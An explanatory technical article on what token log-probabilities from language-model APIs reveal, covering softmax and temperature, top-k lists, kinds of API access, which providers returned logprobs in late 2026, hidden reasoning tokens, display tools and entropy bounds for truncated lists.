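# What token log-probabilities from a model API reveal about a language model, and what they do not

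## Log-probabilities and the interfaces that return them

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. Most users see only the finished text, but some companies give more to developers who use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. With each piece of text, they return the logarithm of the probability the model gave it and a short list of the most likely alternatives. These logarithms are usually called log-probabilities, or logprobs.

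Logprobs show where an answer could have gone differently and give a rough measure of how uncertain the model was. A shift in them can also be a sign that a provider has changed the model without changing its name. But if the model wrote "yes" and was almost as likely to write "no", the logprobs alone don't let a caller substitute "no" and see what would have followed.

### How a model generates text

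A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run.

The network turns the text so far, called the context, into a list of numbers. It compares that list with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary to give each token a raw score, called a logit. The stored lists stay fixed after training, but the context's list changes with the text, so the same token can score high after one sentence and low after another. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to any particular total.

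A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a vocabulary of K tokens with logits z(1) to z(K), the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. T is the temperature, which the caller can often adjust; at T = 1 it has no effect.

Suppose the context is "The soup is" and the vocabulary holds only four tokens, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1.

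| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Logprob at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Logprob at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.644 | −0.44 | 0.865 | −0.15 |
| cold | 1 | 0.237 | −1.44 | 0.117 | −2.15 |
| ready | 0 | 0.087 | −2.44 | 0.016 | −4.15 |
| gone | −1 | 0.032 | −3.44 | 0.002 | −6.15 |

The logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability. A logprob of zero means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. At T = 1 each logprob is the logit minus the same constant (here 2.44, the logarithm of the softmax total), so logits that differ by 1 give logprobs that differ by 1. The logits cannot be recovered from the logprobs, because scores of 12, 11, 10 and 9 would have produced the same four probabilities.

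Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is. It is the average of the negated logprobs, weighted by each token's probability. Here it is 0.644 × 0.44 + 0.237 × 1.44 + 0.087 × 2.44 + 0.032 × 3.44, or about 0.95 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With four tokens, entropy ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to 1.39, when all four are equally likely.

The server then picks a token at random by generating a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and finding which token's stretch of the interval contains it. "Hot" has the stretch up to 0.644, "cold" the next one up to 0.881, and so on, so a draw of 0.70 gives "cold". The server appends "cold" to the context, the network computes new logits for what follows "The soup is cold", and the cycle repeats until the draw produces a special token that marks the end. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the computation up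 to the draw is deterministic under controlled conditions. The draw introduces the randomness, and because every later probability depends on the tokens already drawn, one unlikely token can change the rest of the text.

Halving the temperature doubles every logit before the softmax. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) gives a short proof of an equivalent rule that is easier to picture. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling. For "hot", 0.644 squared is 0.415, which becomes 0.865 after rescaling. "Gone" drops from about one draw in 31 to one in 470, and the entropy falls to 0.46 nats. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1, and servers usually handle a setting of exactly 0 by picking that token, or nearly so.

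The importance of temperature is clearer when tokens stand for actions. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service agent with four options, one of which is to deny the customer's request. With the same logits, the probability of denial is 0.001 at T = 0.5, 0.019 at T = 1 and 0.079 at T = 2.

A server can report logprobs from before or after the temperature adjustment. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, reports the unadjusted values by default and offers the adjusted ones as an option. With that default and T = 0.5, a caller would see a logprob of −0.44 for "hot", a probability of 64%, even though the server was drawing it 86% of the time.

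### The probability of a longer text

The probability of a sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) gives this chain rule as the starting point for any model that generates text from left to right. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the logprob of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. If "cold", "today" and a full stop have logprobs of −1.44, −0.90 and −0.22, the sequence has a logprob of −2.56 and a probability of exp(−2.56), or 0.077.

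These totals shrink quickly with length. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, which is confident by most standards, the whole text has a probability of about one in 38,000. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe for developers that the company has since archived, mentions the average logprob per token as a common way to choose between sentences. The totals shrink because the probability is divided among very many possible texts. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different continuations of just 20 tokens. Many of them may express the same answer in other words, so the probability of one wording can be far below the probability of the answer.

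### What a request sends and what comes back

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* is the technical reference for one of its main interfaces. As of 9 November 2026, the caller sends the name of a model and a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as "user" or "assistant". Optional settings include a temperature between 0 and 2, a cap on the number of tokens, and up to four strings that end the generation if they appear. The caller can also request logprobs and between 0 and 20 alternatives at each position. OpenAI warns that support for the settings differs by model, particularly for newer ones that reason before answering.

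The server returns the finished message, the reason generation stopped, and a count of the tokens used. If the caller asked for logprobs and the model supports them, each token of the message comes with its own logprob and a top-k list, which gives the k most probable tokens at that position and their logprobs. If the drawn token was not among the 20 most probable, the server replaces its logprob with −9999.0, a placeholder that would invalidate any sum that included it. vLLM instead always returns the drawn token's real logprob, so a list of k can have k + 1 entries, according to its documentation as of 23 November 2026.

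OpenAI's recipe contains a small real example. The task was to sort headlines into four categories, and the headline was "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut". With k = 2, the model GPT-4o mini returned "Art" at −0.028, or 97.23%, and "Sports" at −4.278, or 1.39%. The remaining 1.38% belonged to tokens that a list of two leaves out. (The top-k list is a different thing from top-k sampling, in which the server restricts the draw itself to the k most probable tokens.)

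The caller can choose a few settings before sending a request but has almost no control over generation after that. Gim and Zhong (2025), in *Serve Programs, Not Prompts*, attribute this to the design of serving systems, in which the server scores the possible next tokens, draws one and appends it to the text, repeating until it draws the end token. If the caller drew each token instead, the server would have to send the full distribution every time. Gim and Zhong estimate this at about 200 kilobytes per token for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or 100 megabytes for a 500-token answer, and every token would have to wait for a network round trip. They propose moving the caller's program onto the server, where it could read the distribution and pick the tokens itself. This is a research design, though choosing tokens this way is ordinary for anyone who runs a model on their own machine.

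Even with streaming, in which the server sends tokens as it generates them, the caller can't add input until generation ends. The caller can only read along or close the connection early. Generation ends when the model produces the end token or a preset stop string, when it reaches the token limit, or when a content filter stops it. It also ends when the model requests a tool, such as a weather lookup. The caller then runs the tool and sends the result in a new request, so the caller can add input in the middle of a task but can't choose when.

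### Chats, plain continuation and reasoning tokens

A language model predicts each token from a single sequence of tokens, so a chat has to be converted into that form. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts many openly available models, describes how software turns the list of messages into one sequence, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The sequence normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Even two chat models built on the same Mistral 7B base use different markers, and using the wrong ones makes the output much worse.

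With plain text continuation, the caller submits the sequence itself and the model continues it. A commercial chat interface prevents this, because the server inserts the markers and closes each message. Some interfaces restore part of this control through prefill, where the caller writes the start of the assistant's answer, the software omits the marker that would close it, and the model continues from there. In Hugging Face's example, the prefill is the first few characters of a structured data record, which leads the model to complete the record.

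Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, a stretch of working text before the answer. As the programmer Armin Ronacher writes in *What Is Reasoning* (2026), these tokens "really are just text". OpenAI (2025) documented the format for gpt-oss, its openly available models. Asked for 2 + 2, the model produces a marker for its analysis, a note that this is simple arithmetic, a marker for the final answer, and then the answer. The model generates all of this as a single stream, which software splits afterwards. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, as it stood in 2026, says that callers of its commercial API cannot see the reasoning tokens, although they pay for them and the tokens take up space in the context.

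Each logprob depends on all the text before it, including hidden reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is 4", the token "4" in the answer will have a logprob close to 0, however often the model switched between answers earlier in the reasoning. On models with a separate reasoning field, prefill can go in either the reasoning or the answer. Hugging Face notes that text placed in the answer closes the reasoning before generation starts, while text placed in the reasoning field leaves it open for the model to continue.

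### Five kinds of access

Writers on AI auditing usually sort access into three levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as inputs and outputs only, grey-box access as adding some view of the inner workings, and white-box access as full access to the system. Logprobs fall in the middle level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places them at the same level as the activity of individual neurons and the ability to fine-tune the model on one's own data. That level is too broad to show what a particular interface permits. The five kinds of access below are more precise, and are illustrated with the soup example at T = 1.

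| Access | What the caller can do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send a prompt and read the reply | Sees "cold" |
| Text with a top-k list | Also read the logprobs of the k likeliest tokens at each position | With k = 2, sees "hot" at −0.44 and "cold" at −1.44 |
| Scoring access | Submit any text and get the logprob of each of its tokens | Submits "The soup is gone" and reads −3.44 for "gone" |
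| Control over the text being continued | Decide what text the model continues from, as with prefill | Makes the model go on from "The soup is gone" |
| Weights and activations | Run the model and inspect every quantity in it | Has all four logits and the computation behind them |

The first and last rows are the two ends of a scale. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access to the weights above access to logprobs, since anyone with the weights can compute the logprobs, and ranks access to logprobs above black-box access. The three rows between are separate permissions, and having one does not imply having another.

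A top-k list covers only positions in text the model has generated, so it gives no score for a sentence the caller supplies. According to OpenAI's chat reference of November 2026, logprobs are available only for output tokens. vLLM has separate settings for the logprobs of generated tokens and those of the submitted prompt. This distinction matters for testing because some benchmarks compare the likelihood of given answers. *Chat Templates*, a guide to the popular open-source benchmarking program lm-evaluation-harness, states that such tests work only on plain-continuation interfaces, not on chat interfaces.

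An interface that scores submitted text may not list alternative tokens. A caller could test every candidate for one position, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that may take 100,000 submissions. The server can also score a text without continuing it.

An API can let callers prefill part of the model's response without returning any probabilities. A caller who prefills "The soup is gone" gets a fluent continuation but can't tell that the model gave "gone" a probability of 3%. If the API also returns a top-k list, the caller can partly make up for missing scoring access by feeding in a text one token at a time and looking up each next token in the list. This works until the text reaches a token that is not on the list.

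## What commercial interfaces returned in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 returned no logprobs, and Google had stopped returning them for its Gemini 3 models. Companies such as DeepInfra and Together AI still returned them for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who ran such a model on their own machine could get everything listed below.

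Interfaces change within months, so each row has a date where the provider gives one. "Apparently" marks a claim inferred from the documentation rather than stated in it.

| Provider and date | Logprobs of the answer | Size of top-k list | Logprobs of reasoning tokens | Scoring access | Prefill | Temperature control | Visibility of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol (Nov 2026) | No | None | No | No | No | No | Summary at most |
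| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off (Nov 2026) | Apparently | Unknown | No reasoning tokens | No | No | Apparently | No reasoning to show |
| Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash (from July 2026) | No | None | No | No | No | Ignored | Summary at most |
| Google: Gemini 4 models (Nov 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: newest Claude models (Nov 2026) | No | None | No | No | No | Default only | Omitted, or a summary on request |
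| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's own interface | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepInfra (undated) | Yes | 1 to 20 | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently, by plain continuation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Together AI (undated) | Yes | At least 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Self-hosted, for example with vLLM (Nov 2026) | Yes | Set by the operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |

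### OpenAI: logprobs only with reasoning off

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in 2020 through a completions interface, which continued the text a caller submitted. Callers could also request the submitted text back with a logprob for each token, which gave them scoring access. The chat interface that replaced it doesn't offer this. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the company's most capable and lists the completions interface as "legacy" and "Not supported".

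In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described using logprobs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to judge how far to trust answers drawn from retrieved documents. The developer had to remove the request for logprobs after moving to GPT-5 mini. Another user replied that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered logprobs since o1-preview, released in September 2024. The same user said that a non-reasoning chat variant of GPT-5 lacked them too, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

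Some logprobs later became available again. In a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users compared GPT-5.1 with its successors. All the models they tested returned a logprob for the drawn token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned only one, and requesting two or more produced a server error. Later in the thread, a user reported that GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

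Those failures look more like a fault than a policy, because the users got a generic "server error", whereas the original GPT-5 models gave a specific message that reasoning models do not support logprobs. In a widely read 2026 overview, the technology publisher O'Reilly stated that OpenAI no longer provided any logprobs for GPT-5 models. That fits the first GPT-5 release, but the tests show that it is wrong for GPT-5.1 and later.

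OpenAI made the rule explicit with GPT-6. Callers choose a reasoning effort, which on some models runs from "none" to "max". *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide as of November 2026, tells callers to remove temperature, top_p and the logprob settings whenever the effort is anything but "none". (Top_p limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability.) GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so callers cannot get logprobs from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have one, but Terra defaults to "medium", so a caller who doesn't change the effort gets no logprobs from it.

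The guide implies that those three models return logprobs at "none", but it gives no sample response or list size. OpenAI's general references don't supply these details because they describe request options, not what each model returns. The chat reference allows up to 20 alternatives, and *Create a model response*, OpenAI's reference for the newer Responses interface, has an option to include logprobs with the model's messages. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* reports that the older GPT-4.1 nano accepts a request for 20, but the GPT-5 tests show that a model can return far fewer alternatives than the reference allows.

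Even if the three models return full lists, the log-probabilities will describe the models with reasoning off. Suppose GPT-6 Luna gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 with reasoning set to "none". Reasoning at "medium" could raise or lower that probability, so 0.6 is not an estimate of how often Luna would answer "yes" at that setting. The logprobs describe a different configuration from the one most people use.

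### Google: introduced in 2025, withdrawn by 2026

Google both expanded and reduced access to log-probabilities within about a year. On 16 July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for businesses. The feature covered the chosen token and its top alternatives. Dong, who works in developer relations at Google, wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box".

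The first reports of a withdrawal came three months later and concerned the Gemini API, a separate interface that Google runs for developers. In the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, users reported that requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash that had worked the day before now failed, and one dated the change to 24 October. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash still worked, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI. One user, who had relied on Gemini's logprobs for almost a year, described access that came and went between the two services. Nobody in the thread had found an announcement.

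Vertex AI followed in early 2026. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to reject requests for logprobs that day, and another added that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too. After Gemini 3.6 Flash was released in July 2026, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs, so the loss on 2.5 was either temporary or partial. J_Kvt could not get them from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash on either service.

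J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. Someone, apparently from Google's support staff, replied that the behaviour was "WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". This is the clearest available statement of Google's position, but it is a forum post and gives no reason. Google's detailed changelog for the Gemini API has no entry about logprobs between mid-December 2025 and the end of October 2026, so a developer who relied on it would have learned of the withdrawal from an error message.

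Google also left logprobs out of the Interactions API, which it launched in December 2025 as a common way to reach its models and agents. When LossFunctionary asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, the reply was again that the omission was intentional. Google had simplified the interface by removing "candidates", the alternative complete answers to a prompt, so that developers got the single best one. That explains only part of the omission, because a server can return one answer and still attach a logprob to each of its tokens, as OpenAI's Responses interface does for some models.

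Access to the older models is narrowing as well. On 18 September 2026, Google limited the 2.5 models on the Gemini API to people who had actively used them before, but said it was not deprecating them. On 1 December, it announced that it was deprecating them and would automatically route requests to other models, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a service that copies companies' release notes. Once routing starts, a program that requests a 2.5 model will receive output from a different model.

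It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce four general-purpose models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 13 October and 18 November 2026. The entries describe file types, caching and answer length in detail but don't mention logprobs. Neon works with the older interface through which Gemini 2.5 returned logprobs, so a customer could find out with one request. Neon's lowest thinking level is "low", and a request for "minimal" produces an error. If Google adopted OpenAI's rule of returning logprobs only without reasoning, Neon could not return them, because its reasoning cannot be turned off.

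### Temperature and the other sampling settings

Anthropic has never returned logprobs, according to O'Reilly. Outsiders could still estimate a Claude model's probabilities by sending the same request many times and counting the answers. Until 2026 they could also choose the sampling temperature.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, returns an error if a caller sets temperature, top_p or top_k to anything but the default. The same sampling restriction came with Claude Sonnet 5 in June and with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's model for fast, high-volume work, in October, so it no longer applies only to the larger models. Anthropic also removed the three settings from its Python library in August.

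Default sampling settings matter more when callers cannot change them. In May 2025 Anthropic lowered its default top_p from 0.999 to 0.99 for every model, which makes the server discard the least likely tokens, which together hold roughly 1% of the probability. Developers could set it back at the time, but they cannot do so on a model that rejects non-default values. If the newest models still use 0.99, a token in the discarded tail will never appear at that point in the text, however many times an outsider repeats the request. Someone looking for a rare first word in a reply could collect a million samples and wrongly conclude that its probability was zero.

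Google made a similar change in July 2026, but Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for temperature, top_p and top_k, according to Google Cloud, and the request still succeeds. In the soup example, a caller who asks for T = 0.5 expects "hot" in 86% of replies. If the server draws at T = 1 instead, "hot" will appear in 64%, and the response will not show that the setting was ignored. An error is more useful to anyone taking measurements. Google plans to return errors in future generations of models, according to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach that cites the company's migration guide.

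Anthropic dropped prefill from its new models in February 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.6, and Google did the same in July, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash. OpenAI's current interfaces treat any message labelled "assistant" as a finished earlier turn.

### From full reasoning to summaries

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, developers could read its full reasoning. From May 2025, Claude 4 models returned a summary of their reasoning by default, along with an encrypted copy of the full text. Developers can't read the encrypted copy, but they can send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

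In March 2026 Anthropic added an option to leave out the summary too, which made responses arrive faster. By the time Claude Fable 5 appeared in June, the newest models left out the summary unless the caller asked for it. Anthropic states that Fable 5's raw chain of thought is "never returned". The interface can also refuse requests it classifies as "reasoning extraction", under terms that forbid customers to reverse-engineer or duplicate the model's outputs.

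Since May 2026, each response from Anthropic's API has included a count of the thinking tokens. Customers pay for these tokens whether or not they see a summary of the thinking. The count shows how much the model wrote before answering, which may indicate how difficult the question was for it, but does not reveal what the model wrote.

OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements. OpenAI returns reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, for use in later requests. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes "thought signatures", encrypted representations of the model's thinking that serve the same purpose. O'Reilly reports that all three companies offer summaries of their closed models' reasoning, and that OpenAI requires a valid government ID to access them. It says they reportedly hide the full reasoning partly for fear of distillation.

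A summary of a model's reasoning omits much of what a developer needs to explain a wrong answer. O'Reilly points out that a developer with the full text can tell whether the model misread the question, made a faulty step or sampled a wrong final token by chance. Suppose the model reaches 4, switches to 5, finds an error and returns to 4. From a summary, the developer might learn only that the model added the numbers and checked the result.

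Only logprobs for the original reasoning tokens would show the probability of "5" at the point where the reasoning switched, and none of the three companies documents a way to get them. Logprobs for the summary would give only the probability of the summary's wording.

Callers also cannot turn off hidden reasoning on two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 (released in September 2026) and Claude Fable 5.2 (released in November). Earlier Claude models could answer directly, so a researcher could compare their answers with and without reasoning.

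### Open-weight models

Commercial hosts of open-weight models return much of what the closed providers withhold. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* describes a logprob for every output token and a list of 1 to 20 alternatives, using DeepSeek-V3 as the example. A caller can therefore get logprobs for that model even if DeepSeek's own interface doesn't return them.

DeepInfra also has an interface that appears to work by plain continuation, much as GPT-3's did. In its example, the caller submits "I have this dream" and the model continues with ", where every time". The four tokens have logprobs of −2.66, −0.40, −3.16 and −0.14, which sum to −6.35, so the continuation has a probability of about 1 in 570. The response lists only the drawn tokens, so the caller can see that "every" had a probability of about 4%, but not which tokens were more likely.

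Another of DeepInfra's examples gives "Hello" a logprob of −0.0023, "Hi" −1.42 and "Hey" −3.87. These convert to probabilities of 99.8%, 24.2% and 2.1%, which add up to 126%. Probabilities for alternatives at one position can't total more than 100%, so the figures must be made up for illustration. Adding up the probabilities is also a quick way to check any real top-k list.

Together AI's *Log probabilities* documents a similar service, which returns one entry per output token. Both of its examples turn off reasoning in a small Qwen model that supports it, so they don't show whether the API also returns logprobs for reasoning tokens when reasoning is on.

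When a model is self-hosted, the server computes probabilities for both the reasoning tokens and the reply tokens. The operator can record them all, score any text, write the start of the reasoning or the reply, and set any temperature.

Some of this still depends on the operator's settings. Text Generation Inference, a server program from Hugging Face, returns logprobs for the submitted prompt only if the operator enables them at launch, according to a forum answer in *Add scores output from TGI*. It normally returns a list of the top tokens instead of the full set of logits. An operator who needs the full set can run the weights with other software or change the program. A hosting company's customers have to accept the host's settings.

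## What a display of token probabilities shows

An API returns logprobs as a long list of numbers, which several tools display as coloured text. GenAIScript, Microsoft's tool for writing scripts that call language models, colours each token on a scale from blue for high probability to red for low. Microsoft's guide to this feature, *LogProbs*, demonstrates it on a short poem by GPT-4o. If the user also requests alternative tokens, the colour shows the entropy of the alternatives instead, and a separate log lists the alternatives at each position. After "In the", the log lists "hush" and "quiet" as well as "whisper".

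The two colour schemes can disagree. Suppose the server draws a token that had a probability of 10%, while another token had the remaining 90%. The first scheme marks the token as unlikely, but the second marks the position as fairly certain because its entropy is only 0.33 nats.

Columbia University's *TokenProbe* is a web tool that shows each predicted token, its probability and the alternatives as the model generates text. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a workbench for humanities scholars that shows two models' answers side by side. It leaves tokens with a probability above about 70% uncoloured, plots entropy as a curve along the text and shows each answer as a grid with one coloured cell per token. Switching on the colours sends the prompt to the model again, so the colours describe a new response, which may differ from the first. *LogitScope* (2026) describes a tool that colours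 tokens by a measure the user chooses, such as probability or entropy.

*LLM-FACETS* (2026) presents a tool for auditors without technical training. The tool uses dark green for token probabilities of 80% and above, light green from 60%, yellow from 40%, orange from 20% and red below 20%. As of May 2026, *LLM-FACETS* listed OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that returned logprobs.

### One coloured sentence

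OpenAI's chat reference includes a sample reply to the message "Hello!". The sample lists GPT-6 Sol as the model, but its timestamp is from December 2023, long before that model existed, so the numbers only illustrate the format. The colours below follow the thresholds in *LLM-FACETS*.

| Token drawn | Probability | Next most likely token | Its probability | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 72.8% | Hi | 26.7% | Light green |
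| ! | 97.6% | there | 2.3% | Dark green |
| How | over 99.9% | end of message | 0.002% | Dark green |
| can | 98.4% | may | 1.6% | Dark green |
| I | over 99.9% | assist | 0.0001% | Dark green |
| assist | 95.5% | help | 4.5% | Dark green |
| you | over 99.9% | today | 0.0003% | Dark green |
| today | 99.6% | ? | 0.4% | Dark green |
| ? | 99.9% | ? and a line break | 0.08% | Dark green |

Each row gives the distribution for one token, given the tokens already drawn. The 97.6% for the exclamation mark is its probability after "Hello", and the response doesn't include its probability after "Hi". If the server had drawn "Hi", every later row could have been different.

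The display also lists alternatives without showing what would have followed them. For example, it doesn't show whether "help" would have led to "help you today?". Assuming that it would is harmless here, but a similar assumption is riskier when the alternative to "yes" is "no", because a model that starts with "no" may go on to qualify or reverse it. The displays show only the first token of each alternative, although Berry writes that they show the "counterfactual history" of each word. Seeing the continuations requires generating more text, for example with *LLM Token Tree*, which can run one prompt up to 100 times and overlay the results.

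Comparisons between models have the same problem. Berry asked two models about an essay by Italo Calvino and compared the 26th token of each answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash's token had a probability of 11.8%, and GPT-4o's had a probability of 49.3%. The answers had different tokens at 281 positions, almost the full length of the shorter one, so by the 26th token each model was continuing a different text. Berry reads the gap in probability as a difference in where the models are uncertain, but the different preceding text could also explain it. A fair comparison would give both models the same preceding tokens, which requires scoring access or prefill.

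### Why a token can have a low probability

The colour of a token doesn't show why its probability is low. Sometimes the probability is split among different ways of saying the same thing. In *Understanding of logprob and top_logprob*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a model's reply began with the token "COVID", which had a probability of 11.8%. The other candidates were "Sym" (46.9%, presumably the start of "Symptoms"), "The" (25.1%), "According" (8.2%) and "People" (4.7%). All five look like ways to open the same answer.

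A low probability can also reflect a choice of format rather than content. OpenAI's recipe asked GPT-4o mini to complete the sentence "My least favorite TV show". The tokens "is", which continues the sentence, and "My", which restarts it, each had a probability of 49.25%.

Factual differences between possible tokens can be easy to miss. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* examines GPT-4o's answer for the height in metres of Mount Bartle Frere, in Australia. After "1,", the token "611" had a probability of 99.3% and "622" had 0.7%. These tokens give heights of 1,611 and 1,622 metres, so at most one can be right.

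The five-colour scheme would mark "COVID" red, "is" yellow and "611" dark green, so the strongest warning would fall on a choice of wording, with no warning on the factual conflict. A reader has to look at the alternative tokens to tell these cases apart, and even then a high probability doesn't mean the answer is correct.

Displays that colour whole words need a rule for combining token probabilities. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) averages the logprobs of the tokens in each word. Averaging can hide an uncertain token. If the three tokens of a name have probabilities of 20%, 100% and 100%, the name has a probability of 20%, but averaging gives 58%.

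Villavicencio and colleagues also tested how people respond to such colours. They gave 192 participants eight difficult medical questions with AI answers prepared in advance, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw each word shaded by its uncertainty, while others saw uncertainty for whole reasoning steps, for whole answers, or not at all. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not reliably improve accuracy. This may be because most words in a fluent answer have high probabilities, so the few shaded ones make the rest look trustworthy.

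### What the cut-off hides

A top-k list leaves out most of the vocabulary, so entropy calculated from it is incomplete. Suppose the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, the top 20 hold 97% of the probability, and the twentieth has a probability of 0.002. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the tokens, and the list gives 20 of those terms exactly. The other 199,980 tokens share the remaining probability of 0.03, and none can have a probability above 0.002, or it would be on the list.

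No hidden token has a probability above 0.002, so each has a negated logprob of at least −ln 0.002, or 6.21. The hidden tokens' contribution to the entropy is the probability-weighted average of those values multiplied by the tokens' total probability of 0.03, so it is at least 0.03 × 6.21, or 0.19 nats. It equals this minimum only if 15 hidden tokens have a probability of 0.002 each and the rest have zero.

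For the upper bound, the sum is largest when the hidden tokens are all equally likely. Each then has a probability of 0.03/199,980, or 1.5 × 10^−7, and a negated logprob of 15.71. The hidden part is therefore at most 0.03 × 15.71, or 0.47 nats. In general, if N hidden tokens share a probability of ε and the last listed token has probability m,

ε ln(1/m) ≤ hidden entropy ≤ ε ln(N/ε)

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) applies the same upper bound to servers that draw from a limited number of tokens. If only 50 tokens are eligible, 30 are hidden, and the bound falls to 0.21 nats.

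Some methods rescale the listed probabilities to sum to 1 before calculating entropy, but this doesn't recover the entropy contributed by unlisted tokens. If the 20 listed terms add up to 1.50 nats, rescaling gives 1.52, while the true entropy is between 1.69 and 1.97. *AdaKP* (2026) derives a general limit on the shortfall, which is 0.50 nats in this case. It also gives an example in which the rescaled figure is too high, but the example requires a hidden token more probable than the listed ones. With a true top-k list, the rescaled figure is always too low, because rescaling moves probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

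In March 2025, a user posted the top-20 token lists for a poem in the forum thread *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*. After "Whispers of forgotten dreams", the server drew "are", which was not on the list. The 20 listed tokens held 94.5% of the probability, and the last of them had 0.3%, so "are" had at most 0.3%. The listed tokens contribute 2.17 nats to the entropy. With a vocabulary of 200,000, the unlisted tokens would add between 0.32 and 0.83 nats.

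Poetry is a hard case because so many words could come next. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) measured how much probability the most likely tokens held across 12 models. The top token held 57–65%, the top five held 88–98% and the top 20 held 95–99.7%. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) reports that far less was missing for a frontier model whose API returned 20 tokens. Over 120 positions, the list omitted 0.022% of the probability on average, which would hide less than 0.01 nats.

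The effect of shortening a list of token probabilities depends on the task. In *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, Sneiderman (2026) ran four models on his own servers, collected up to about 99,000 logprobs per position, and then shortened the lists. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy was the same with 5 tokens as with 99,000. In 140 open-ended completions, keeping only the top 20 tokens removed more than 1% of the probability at about one in five positions. A loss of 1% can hide up to 0.17 nats of entropy.

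On mathematics problems, using only the top 20 tokens instead of the full vocabulary made little difference. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) uses entropy to separate right answers from wrong ones, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Phi-3.5-mini, switching from the top 20 to the full vocabulary typically changed the score by 0.002. The largest changes, about 0.03, were on the harder problem sets, for statistics that describe the shape of the entropy values. In those cases, the top 20 gave slightly better scores.

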